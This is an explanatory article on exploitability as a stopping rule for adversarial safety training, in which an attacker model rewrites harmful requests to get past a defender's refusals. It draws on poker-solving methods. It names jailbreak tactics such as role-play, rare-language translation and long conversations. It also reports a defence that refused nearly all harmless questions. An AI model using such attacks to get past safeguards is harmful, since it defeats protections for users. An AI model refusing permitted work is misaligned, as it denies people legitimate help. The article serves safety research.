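# Exploitability as a stopping criterion for adversarial safety training

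## What is exploitability, and why stop safety training on it?

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how far its result against the opponent best suited to beat it falls short of the best result a player could guarantee. People who write programs for poker and similar games use it to judge how close a program is to perfect play, and so when to stop computing. Adversarial safety training, in which one language model attacks another, resembles these games closely enough that a developer might use the same measure to decide when to stop training.

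A language model is a program that replies to a prompt by generating text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from data. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusal. Developers can collect those wordings and train the model on them, but according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a model that has learned to deflect a fixed collection of attacks stays open to attackers who change their approach. Many developers therefore automate the attacker. An attacker model searches for prompts that make a defender misbehave, the defender (the model being made safe, together with any filters deployed with it) learns to resist them, and the attacker searches again. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a commercial use of this method, in which an automated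 attacker, trained by trial and error, looks for faults in a browser agent already on the market so that engineers can patch them.

### One round of training

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical round of the method.

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt. Half of the 26,000 seeds describe something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half describe something innocent that looks similar, such as a program that reads public ones.
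2. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful request gets a disguise, and an innocent one gets a suspicious appearance.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies to it.
4. A judge, which is a separate model, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. The judge's labels become rewards. The defender gains when its reply is harmless and loses when it is harmful. It also gains for refusing harmful prompts and answering innocent ones, and loses for the reverse. The attacker's game rewards are the same numbers with the sign flipped. A learning algorithm then adjusts both players so that whatever earned reward becomes more likely.

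Without the innocent seeds, a defender could win by refusing everything, since it would never do harm. Liu and colleagues saw nearly this outcome when they compared their method with a rival defence, LLM-LAT, on one Llama model. LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful replies, but the share of harmless test questions that the model would still answer fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Designs differ in whether the attacker and defender share a model and whether they learn at the same time. Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles. In *MAGIC* (2026), the two sides take turns, with one frozen while the other trains towards its best reply. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues train two separate models at the same time. They describe the older standard procedure as alternating between attacker and defender "until some convergence criterion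 is met". Which criterion to use is an open question, and exploitability is a candidate with a precise definition.

### Definitions

A strategy is a complete rule for playing. The attacker's strategy $A$ is a probability distribution over the prompts it might send. The defender's strategy $D$ gives a probability distribution over replies for each prompt it might receive, so a model with frozen parameters is a strategy. The harm rate $h(A,D)$ is the probability that the judge finds the reply harmful when $A$ attacks $D$. A higher harm rate is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender, so the game is zero-sum. Only defenders that refuse at most a stated share of innocent prompts are permissible.

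Paulus and colleagues object that safety training is not really zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker can win by driving the defender into gibberish, which is neither a compliant answer nor a good deflection. They therefore give the attacker its own objective. Their objection is a good reason to choose training rewards carefully, but it matters less for measuring a finished defender, because the game scored by $h$ alone is zero-sum whatever rewards produced the two players.

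A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opposing strategy. A developer releases a defender and attackers then study it at leisure, so the attacker's best response is the one to worry about. Its success rate is the worst-case harm rate:

$$H(D) = \max_{A} h(A,D)$$

The game value is the lowest worst-case harm rate that any permissible defender can reach:

$$v^* = \min_{D} \max_{A} h(A,D) = \max_{A} \min_{D} h(A,D)$$

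The second equality is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. It holds when each side has finitely many options and may randomise among them. It means that the defender can hold the harm rate down to $v^*$ against anyone, and that the attacker can push it up to $v^*$ against anyone. Exploitability is the defender's distance from that mark:

$$E(D) = H(D) - v^*$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, the harm rate at any equilibrium equals $v^*$, and the defender's equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

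Game solvers often track both players at once. NashConv adds the defender's gap from the game value to the attacker's:

$$\text{NashConv}(A,D) = \big[H(D) - v^*\big] + \big[v^* - \min_{D'} h(A,D')\big] = H(D) - \min_{D'} h(A,D')$$

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, interpret NashConv as a distance from equilibrium. It is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that the game value cancels, so NashConv can be calculated without knowing it. Neither bracketed term can be negative, so NashConv is also an upper bound on the defender's exploitability.

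Papers define exploitability differently, so readers comparing published figures need to check which definition each paper uses. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as above, for a single strategy. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) defines it as the sum over both players, which is NashConv. In *OpenSpiel*, a widely used software library for games, Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) divide that sum by the number of players.

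### Three kinds of attack

Suppose attackers have only three methods: role-play, translation into a rare language, and long conversations that gradually weaken the defender's resistance. The figures are invented.

| Kind of attack | Share of the co-trained attacker's attempts | Current defender fails on | Best permissible defender fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Translation | 50% | 2% | 5% |
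| Long conversation | 0% | 40% | 5% |

The last column follows from an assumption that the limit on refusals keeps the three failure rates from adding up to less than 15 points. At that minimum, a defender can be stricter about role-play only by being more lenient about another method. At least one of the three rates must be 5% or higher, so no permissible defender has a worst case under 5%. An attacker who uses the three methods equally often succeeds at the average of the three rates, which is at least 5% against any permissible defender. A defender with a 5% failure rate on each method holds every attacker to 5%, so $v^* = 5\%$.

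The co-trained attacker, which learned alongside the defender, splits its attempts evenly between role-play and translation. It succeeds $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5\%$ of the time, which is the attack success rate the developer sees in the training log. The best response is to use long conversations every time, so the worst-case harm rate is 40% and the exploitability is $40 - 5 = 35$ points.

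NashConv for this pair is higher. The attacker never tries long conversations, so a permissible defender could place all 15 points of failure there and reach a harm rate of zero. NashConv is then $40 - 0 = 40$ points, of which the defender could gain 35 by changing strategy and the attacker 5. Under OpenSpiel's convention, the "exploitability" of the same pair would be 20.

The co-trained attacker could plausibly overlook a method that works 40% of the time, because learned attackers tend to settle on a few tactics. Liu and colleagues sorted their attackers' prompts into 35 known tactics and found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. Their co-trained attacker was more varied, with no tactic above 30%, but by their measure of variety it still used the equivalent of only 4.6 tactics regularly.

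The same kind of gap appears in games where exploitability can be computed exactly. Timbers and colleagues took a program that had learned Leduc poker, a six-card form of the game, and played it against a much stronger program. The weaker program lost 0.72 points a game on average. Its NashConv was 4.78 summed over the two seats, so an opponent built specifically to beat it would have won about 2.4 points a game, more than three times as much. The stronger program played soundly, but sound play doesn't exploit many of a weak opponent's mistakes.

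### Near the best possible, or safe enough

Rearranging the definition of exploitability gives the relation on which a stopping rule has to rest:

$$H(D) = v^* + E(D)$$

Training can shrink only the second term. The game value depends on the developer's setup: how many refusals are acceptable, what the model and its filters can do, which attackers count, and what the judge classifies as harmful.

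Suppose the developer notices the long conversations, trains on them, and arrives at a defender that fails on 5% of each kind of attack. Its exploitability is zero because no permissible defender has a better worst case. By the standard of game solving, training is finished. But if the developer's tolerance for harm is 0.1%, this defender's harm rate is fifty times too high. More training of the same kind cannot help, because every defender it could produce has a worst-case harm rate of at least 5%. The developer would have to change the game itself, perhaps by adding a filter, accepting more refusals, or restricting what users can submit. The change would have to be large enough that the three failure rates could sum to 0.3 percentage points instead of 15.

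A defender can also meet the tolerance while still having room to improve, as when its worst-case harm rate is 0.08% in a game with a value of 0.01%.

The decision to release should depend on the worst-case harm rate alone, not on exploitability. Since $v^*$ cannot be negative, a defender with a low worst-case harm rate also has low exploitability. Exploitability is useful when the worst-case harm rate is too high for release. If exploitability is large, further training can still lower the harm rate. If it is close to zero, the developer can stop training and work on the filters, the refusal limit or the product. Liu and colleagues prove that equilibrium implies safe replies, but their theorem assumes that a plain refusal is always available and always counts as safe. Under a binding limit on refusals, a refusal is not always available.

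A real experiment had a similar result to the example. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, were early in applying exploitability to language models. They built populations of attackers and defenders from a three-billion-parameter model and had them hold three-turn conversations. Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, which they took as a sign that the game was near equilibrium. The success rate of first-turn attacks, which came from a fixed set, dropped from 52% to 1%, but about 10% of the attacks that the attacker model wrote on later turns still succeeded. The comparison is loose because their exploitability is measured in units of a learned toxicity score, summed over both players. The best responses used to calculate it also came from training, so part of that 10% may be exploitability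 that further iterations would have removed. Even so, a developer who stopped training based on the exploitability curve alone would have released a model that failed against about 10% of later-turn attacks.

Most recent systems do not compute exploitability, because nobody can search every prompt for the true best response to a language model. Instead, they infer convergence by monitoring the attacker used in training. *CHASE* (2026) treats shrinking gains from one training cycle to the next as a sign of convergence. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) explicitly use a stable win rate as a practical substitute for NashConv. They train a bank's customer-support agent against a model that plays misleading customers, and compute the agent's win rate only over scenarios that the customer model is able to win. They stop once that rate has been at least 60% in two consecutive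 matches and has changed by no more than 5 points since the previous match. They met this rule after the fifth match, at a win rate of 62%.

They do not treat that as permission to deploy, and they propose a separate, stricter gate for fraud, account compromise and identity checks, such as a 90% win rate against the latest attacker. But both gates use the attacker from training. In the three-attack example, that attacker's success rate could stay at 1.5% from match to match, which would satisfy both gates, while long-conversation attacks still succeeded 40% of the time.

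## How do game solvers know when to stop?

People who solve games have a better test than a stable win rate if they can compute a true best response. They stop when an opponent playing that best response would gain less than a set tolerance. The best-known case is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker whose rules fix the size of bets and the number of raises. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the game is "essentially weakly solved". A weak solution is a strategy that secures at least the game value from the opening position. The paper's strategy falls short of that by 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per game, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

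### A lifetime of poker

The word "essentially" rests on a tolerance of one thousandth of a big blind per game. Bowling and colleagues derived it by imagining someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always plays the best response without error. That comes to about 61 million games. Luck moves the result of a single game by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), and averaging over $n$ games divides that figure by $\sqrt{n}$. A normally distributed result lands at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

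$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per game. If the strategy's exploitability is below this, the perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of not being ahead after a lifetime of play, and so cannot count on showing with 95% confidence that the strategy is imperfect.

This argument is about whether an opponent could detect the exploitability. At an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per game, the perfect opponent would still win about 61,000 big blinds over a lifetime on average, but luck would swing the total by about 39,000 either way. The threshold also depends on how much evidence one opponent can gather, since a hundred such players who pooled their results could detect an exploitability ten times smaller.

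### Computing the best response

Using the tolerance required measuring exploitability to the same precision. Fixing one player's strategy turns poker into a one-player problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the other player's decisions, the program weights the fixed player's possible hands by how likely the fixed strategy was to reach that point with them, then picks the action with the highest expected winnings. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives the size of limit hold'em as about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states. Visiting each one would take about ten years, even at three billion a second.

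Johanson and colleagues found ways to avoid most of those visits. The opponent cannot see the responder's cards, so their method calculates the probabilities of the opponent's hands once and reuses them for all of the responder's hands, up to 1,326. Ranking hands by strength speeds up the comparison at the end of a game, and deals that differ only in their suits can often share one calculation. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts. The computation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors, and the answer was exact apart from rounding.

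Once researchers could calculate exploitability exactly, they found that match results were a poor guide to the worst case, as in Leduc poker. In the 2010 computer poker competition, the top-ranked program beat one rival by about 3 thousandths of a big blind per game, yet its exploitability was 300 in the same unit, compared with the rival's 135. An extended version of the poker paper, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), compares older programs' exploitability with their losses to Cepheus, the program that plays the 2015 solution.

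| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Between 2008 and 2009, Hyperborean's results against a nearly perfect opponent improved slightly, but its exploitability rose by 65%. A developer who looked only at match results would have concluded that the program was getting better.

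Low exploitability in a simplified game does not guarantee low exploitability in the real one. Before 2015, researchers grouped similar poker hands together, solved the smaller game and used the resulting strategy in real poker. When Johanson and colleagues tracked two such strategies during training, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then rose slowly, while exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. They describe this as a form of overfitting. A safety developer who tests only against a fixed list of attack types runs a similar risk, since the listed attacks are a simplified version of what users can send.

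### Regret and average strategies

How does a program get close to equilibrium in the first place? Most poker solvers rely on a theorem about regret. Suppose an attacker and a defender play $T$ rounds and revise their strategies as they go. A player's average regret is how much better, per round, the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same sequence of opposing strategies. In the notation of the safety game,

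$$R_A = \max_{A'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(A',D_t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(A_t,D_t)$$

$$R_D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(A_t,D_t) - \min_{D'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(A_t,D')$$

Now let $\bar{D}$ be the defender's average strategy, which picks one of $D_1,\dots,D_T$ at random and plays it, and define $\bar{A}$ in the same way. The average of $h(A',D_t)$ over the rounds is then simply $h(A',\bar{D})$. When the two regrets are added, the harm rate that actually occurred cancels:

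$$R_A + R_D = \max_{A'} h(A',\bar{D}) - \min_{D'} h(\bar{A},D') = \text{NashConv}(\bar{A},\bar{D})$$

If neither player's regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, NashConv is at most $2\varepsilon$. Neither player can then gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, so the players' average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) gives this as a well-known result and builds its algorithm on it.

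The theorem applies to the players' average strategies, and their latest strategies can be far worse. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock, and each then plays whatever would have beaten the other's last move, so they tie on rock, then paper, then scissors. After these three rounds, neither player would have scored better by repeating any single move, so both have zero regret, and their average strategies are the exact equilibrium of one third each. But each player's latest strategy is to play scissors every time, which always loses to rock. Safety developers normally deploy the latest version of a model, not a randomly chosen version from training, so low regret during training does not guarantee that the deployed model is hard to exploit.

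Zinkevich and colleagues' algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), tracks regret separately at every point where a player has to decide. An action's regret is how much more the player would have won by always taking that action there. On the next pass, CFR chooses among the actions with positive total regret, in proportion to those totals. The player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decision points. Its guaranteed limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of passes, so halving the limit takes four times as many passes.

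Bowling and colleagues used a variant of CFR called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad comes back into use as soon as it proves helpful. CFR+ also goes through the entire game on each pass, whereas most implementations of CFR sample parts of it. They ran 1,579 passes on 4,800 processor cores over 68.5 days.

They published the last strategy rather than the average, because they had noticed that the exploitability of the current strategies regularly approached zero under CFR+. They also computed the average, found it more exploitable and discarded it. The regret theorem could not have justified this choice, and for a time it was unclear whether the theorem applied to CFR+. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) recounts that the original convergence proof relied on the link between regret and exploitability, but CFR+ did not meet the conditions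 for that link because it updates its players in turn. The claim about poker was unaffected because it rested on the measured best response.

Measuring exploitability also saves computation. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that CFR+ converges much faster in practice than its theoretical bound implies, so running it until the theory guaranteed the tolerance would take far longer than necessary.

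### Double oracle

CFR+ needs to go through the whole game, which is impossible when there are too many strategies to list. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) studied such a problem in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, where a robot plans a path and an adversary places sensors to detect it. Their method, double oracle, builds a small set of strategies for each side. An "oracle" is any procedure that returns a best response.

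1. Give each side one or more starting strategies.
2. Solve the restricted game in which both sides may use only the strategies collected so far. This yields a mixture for each side, $A_t$ and $D_t$.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching the full game.
4. Stop if the two best responses pass the test below. Otherwise add them to the collections and return to step 2.

The test uses the fact that the two best-response values bracket the game value:

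$$\min_{D'} h(A_t,D') \;\le\; v^* \;\le\; \max_{A'} h(A',D_t)$$

The left side is the harm rate that the attacker's mixture achieves against the defender that best resists it. It cannot be higher than $v^*$, because no attacker can guarantee more than that. The right side is the worst-case harm rate of the defender's mixture, which cannot be lower than $v^*$, because no defender can guarantee less. The gap between the two sides is NashConv. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík et al., 2020) stops once the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and proves that the two mixtures then form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

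Bowling and colleagues gave the same kind of bracket for the poker solution, showing that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind to the dealer. The bracket is about 2 thousandths wide, twice the reported exploitability, because exploitability is averaged over the two seats.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the test. Each game scores 1 if the first player wins, −1 if the second player wins and 0 for a draw, so the game value is 0. Both players start with only rock.

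| Round | Moves collected by both | Solution of the restricted game | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Both play rock | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Both play paper | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round each player's best response is paper, and in the second it is scissors. The gap does not shrink until every move is in the collection. Adam and colleagues point out that in some games it can widen before it closes.

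*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) reports that double-oracle programs more often stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than some threshold from one round to the next. This shortcut fails on the game in the table. The value there is 0 in every round, so the program would stop at round 2 with both players committed to paper, which loses to scissors every time. The stable win rates from the previous section have the same weakness, because they also measure change among known strategies.

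Capping the number of rounds is no safer. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each pick a number and the larger one wins a point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. If both start at zero, the best response is always to go one higher, so double oracle raises the number by only one each round. With 20-bit numbers, it needs about a million rounds to reach the equilibrium, where both pick the largest number. Until then the gap stays at 4 points, the largest possible. Zhang and Sandholm add that in real games, even very large ones, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play. That is a reason to try the method, but a developer who stops after a hundred rounds still needs to check the gap.

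Part of the trouble is that the solution of the restricted game ignores every strategy outside it. If only rock and paper are available, the solution is pure paper, which loses a full point per game to scissors. A player who chose rock one third of the time and paper two thirds would lose at most a third of a point per game to any opponent. This is the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture of rock and paper can achieve. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this quantity the population exploitability and choose new strategies to reduce it. They also prove that if a method picks its mixtures using only results from the restricted game, then even with exact best responses there are games in which it either never reaches equilibrium or must first collect every strategy.

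### When the oracle is learned

In large games the oracle is usually a learning algorithm. Lanctot and colleagues generalised double oracle into policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which each new strategy is a neural network trained by trial and error against the opponent's current mixture. PSRO simulates games to fill in a table of how every collected strategy does against every other, and a solver computes the next mixtures from that table. The basic procedure has no stopping test, and a faster parallel version fixes the number of training levels in advance.

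Replacing an exact best response with a learned one can make the gap between the upper and lower values look smaller than it is. A learned attacker may miss the best attack, which makes the upper value too low, and a learned defender may miss the best defence, which makes the lower value too high. Suppose that in round 2 of the table neither player's oracle finds scissors. The best remaining reply to paper is then paper, so both values come out as 0 and the test passes, though the true gap is 2.

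The guarantee still holds if the size of the error is known. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if every best response is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum, double oracle ends at an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. More generally, if each oracle falls short by at most $\delta$, the true gap is at most the measured gap plus $2\delta$. But training a neural network does not produce a value for $\delta$. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) train attackers and defenders of computer networks until training converges or for a fixed number of updates, then treat the result as an approximate best response. This is a reasonable way to continue the loop, but it means that a small measured gap may come from an undertrained attacker.

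Frost and colleagues calculate the attackers' best response exactly but only approximate the defence's. Their attackers choose from a short list of hand-written tactics, so the program can try each one. The defence has far too many options for that, so the program uses a learned oracle instead. Frost and colleagues therefore claim only an "approximate empirical equilibrium". This arrangement is better for a safety developer than the reverse, because the exact calculation gives the defender's worst case, though only against attackers who keep to the list.

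### What made the poker rule valid

The poker rule worked because it had an exact best response, a unit with a clear meaning and a tolerance derived from how people use the game. Safety training lacks an exact best response, and the meaning of its unit is only partly clear, but it could derive a tolerance from how people use the model.

A big blind is a sum of money, and the rules of poker determine who wins it. The harm rate is also easy to understand, but it depends on a judge who can be wrong, and a rude answer counts as much as instructions for a weapon unless someone weights them differently.

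Developers could set a tolerance based on how a model is used, but the lifetime argument from poker would not apply. A poker player who cannot tell a slight edge from luck has little reason to care about it, whereas a harmful reply does damage whether or not anyone can estimate the underlying rate. If best-responding attackers make a million attempts against a defender with a worst-case harm rate of 0.1%, about a thousand will succeed. Developers therefore have to base a safety tolerance on the number of attacks and the damage each successful one does.

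Of the things safety training lacks, a best response is the hardest to supply. Johanson and colleagues could compute one for poker because the rules list every legal action and every possible deal, and because regularities in the game cut the computing time from ten years to a day. The prompts a language model accepts have no known structure that allows a similar shortcut. Safety developers have to rely on attackers found by search or training, whose success rates give only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is.

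## How is exploitability estimated when no best response can be computed?

In large games, researchers build the strongest opponent they can and measure how much it wins against the strategy being tested. As in limit poker, freezing that strategy leaves a single-player problem, because the frozen player's moves become chance events with fixed probabilities. Ordinary search and trial-and-error learning can tackle such problems, and Timbers and colleagues note that the optimal solution is a best response.

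Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, used this approach to check programs that play two-player video games. They froze each program and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponents could exploit both programs trained with PSRO, the learned version of double oracle, and programs trained by neural fictitious self-play, in which each player learns to beat its opponent's average past strategy. Both methods aim at equilibrium, so a developer cannot assume that a program is hard to exploit just because its training method has that aim.

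### Why the result is a lower bound

Let $\hat{A}$ be the attacker that the search or training produced. It is one of the attackers that the definition of the worst-case harm rate already covers, so

$$h(\hat{A},D) \le \max_A h(A,D) = H(D)$$

$$h(\hat{A},D) - v^* \le H(D) - v^* = E(D)$$

Apart from sampling error, an attacker's success rate is a lower bound on the worst-case harm rate, however the developer obtained the attacker. It can therefore show that a defender is not ready, but it can't show that the defender is ready. If the developer's tolerance is 0.1% and a fresh attacker succeeds 10% of the time, the defender is not ready. If the attacker succeeds 0.01% of the time, the worst-case harm rate could still be anything from 0.01% to 100%.

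The second line also requires the game value, which nobody knows for a language model, but a release decision needs only the first line. Game researchers usually train a response for each side and add the two gains. The sum is a lower bound on NashConv, but it can be higher or lower than the defender's exploitability.

### Local best response

No-limit Texas hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips. The version played in computer competitions has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{14}$ in the limit game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, designed a cheap attacker for it called local best response. The attacker must be able to look up how often the frozen opponent would take each action with each possible hand. It then plays ordinary games of poker:

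1. At the deal, it treats every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the opponent would have acted that way with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. For each bet on a fixed list, it calculates how often the opponent would fold immediately. It assumes that if the opponent stays in, nobody will bet again, and works out its chance of winning over all the cards still to come.
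4. It takes the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if no action has a positive expectation.

If the pot is $P$, the cost of staying in is $c$, the opponent folds with probability $f$ and the attacker otherwise wins with probability $w$, then raising by $a$ is worth

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

The estimate of exploitability is the attacker's average winnings. In the 2016 poker competition, the three leading programs beat each other by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per game. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones, and found that each would lose more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per game to its worst-case opponent, over four times the loss from folding every hand.

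These numbers depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the attacker. Against Slumbot, the runner-up, local best response won 763 thousandths per game when it could choose from 56 bets in every round. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 3,763. Restricting a true best response can never increase its winnings, but this restriction increased the attacker's winnings almost fivefold. Local best response bets as soon as the odds favour it, so it often bets too early or makes the opponent fold while the pot is still small.

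Local best response can even lose to an exploitable opponent. One program in the study had full information about its cards, but its strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Limited to those four actions, an exact best response would have won 90 thousandths per game, but local best response lost 536. Over both seats the game value is zero, so a negative result gives no information about exploitability. When Lisý and Bowling let local best response use all 56 bets in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 thousandths per game from the same program.

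### Learning the response

Local best response assumes that betting will stop after the next action, which is a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replace this rule with a neural network trained to estimate how good each situation is, and combine the network with look-ahead search. Their method also works in games other than poker.

1. The attacker starts with an untrained network. From what the attacker can observe, the network estimates the final result and which moves look promising.
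2. At each decision, the attacker uses the frozen opponent's strategy to calculate the probability of everything the opponent might be hiding, such as its cards. It draws one possibility at random.
3. It simulates play from that point. Its own simulated moves favour options that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, and the opponent's moves come from the frozen strategy.
4. When the simulation reaches a position that the search has not seen before, it stops there and records the network's estimate of the result. If the game has ended, it records the actual result.
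5. After many simulations, the attacker chooses a real move according to how often the simulations chose each one.
6. The network then trains on the finished games. It learns to predict their results and the search's choices, which makes the next searches better.

Timbers and colleagues trained each attacker for 100,000 learning steps, using about 128 specialised processors to play the games and four more to train the network. The method needs constant access to the opponent's strategy, so if the opponent is slow or reveals only its moves, the attacker can plan against an imitation instead. A poor imitation weakens the attacker, but the lower bound still holds if the attacker's final score comes from games against the real opponent.

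### Checking against known answers

In small games, researchers can compute exploitability exactly and check how much of it a learned attacker finds. Against players that move at random, Timbers and colleagues recovered 98% of the true NashConv in Leduc poker and at least 95% in small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard. Against stronger strategies produced by ten iterations of CFR+, they recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% in the same versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard.

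They also tested three crude players of limit hold'em whose exact NashConv is known. The figures, in thousandths of a big blind per game and summed over both seats, are:

| Frozen player | Exact NashConv | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

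The learned attacker does far better than local best response against random play, but slightly worse against the player who always calls. Local best response assumes that betting stops after its next action and that the opponent stays in to the end, which is how this player behaves.

The measured exploitability of the same random player is about 40% higher with the learned attacker than with local best response. A developer who tests two versions of a defender with different attackers therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which version is less exploitable.

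Every attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, so a developer can run several and keep the highest score. The developer should then test that attacker again on new games, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

A method that works in small games may not work in large ones. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against a reconstruction of Slumbot and won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per game. Local best response had won 4,020 from the original Slumbot with the same four actions, once its designers stopped it from betting early. If the reconstruction was faithful, a method that usually found more than 90% of the exploitability in small games found less than a third of it here. The shortfall was visible only because there was a second attacker to compare against, and even 4,020 is only a lower bound. For language models, testers can plant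 a weakness and see whether the attacker finds it, but success may again not carry over, because a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

Relative accuracy also gets worse as exploitability falls toward the level at which training would stop. Timbers and colleagues found that when a strategy's true exploitability is close to zero, small absolute errors become large percentages of it.

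### Attacks on Go programs, and the cost of learning them

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs that they had trained by the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The two programs learned to evaluate positions in different ways. The weaker program won only 23% of its games against the stronger one, but the learned attacker won about 20% of its games against the weaker program and about 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the weaker program was less exploitable.

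Those two results are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the attacker plays both colours equally often, a copy of either program would win half its games against the original, so win rates of 20% or 40% don't show that either program is exploitable.

Timbers and colleagues got a much clearer result by changing the training schedule. An AlphaZero program plays better when it simulates more continuations before each move. They started their attacker against a version that ran one simulation per move and raised the number in stages to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to about 90%. An attacker that started against the full-strength program had presumably won too rarely to learn much. Developers of language models could train a fresh attacker the same way, beginning with an early or weakened version of the defender.

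How long an attack takes to learn is also useful information. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and the strategy that CFR+ produces after seven passes has an exploitability of 1.01. But the attacker took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy, which Timbers and colleagues attribute to its greater complexity. Exploitability does not measure how hard a best response is to find, which matters because real attackers have limited time and money.

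This is a reason to report the whole training curve as well as the final score. But the curve describes only one learning method, and people or other programs may find the same weakness sooner. In the safety game, others may also be able to copy an attack easily even if it was hard to discover.

### Exploiting Diplomacy programs

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, so the two-player theory doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers instead put one attacker against six copies of the frozen program. A seventh copy in the attacker's place would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. If the attacker averages more than that, it shows that the program is exploitable.

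*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested a program called SearchBot against both trained attackers and people. SearchBot starts from a network that imitates human players and adds a search on every turn. Attackers trained against the imitation network scored at least 54%. The first- and second-placed players from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention averaged 22.5% against the same network over 35 games. That is about 8 points above an equal share among the seven players, compared with about 40 for the trained attackers.

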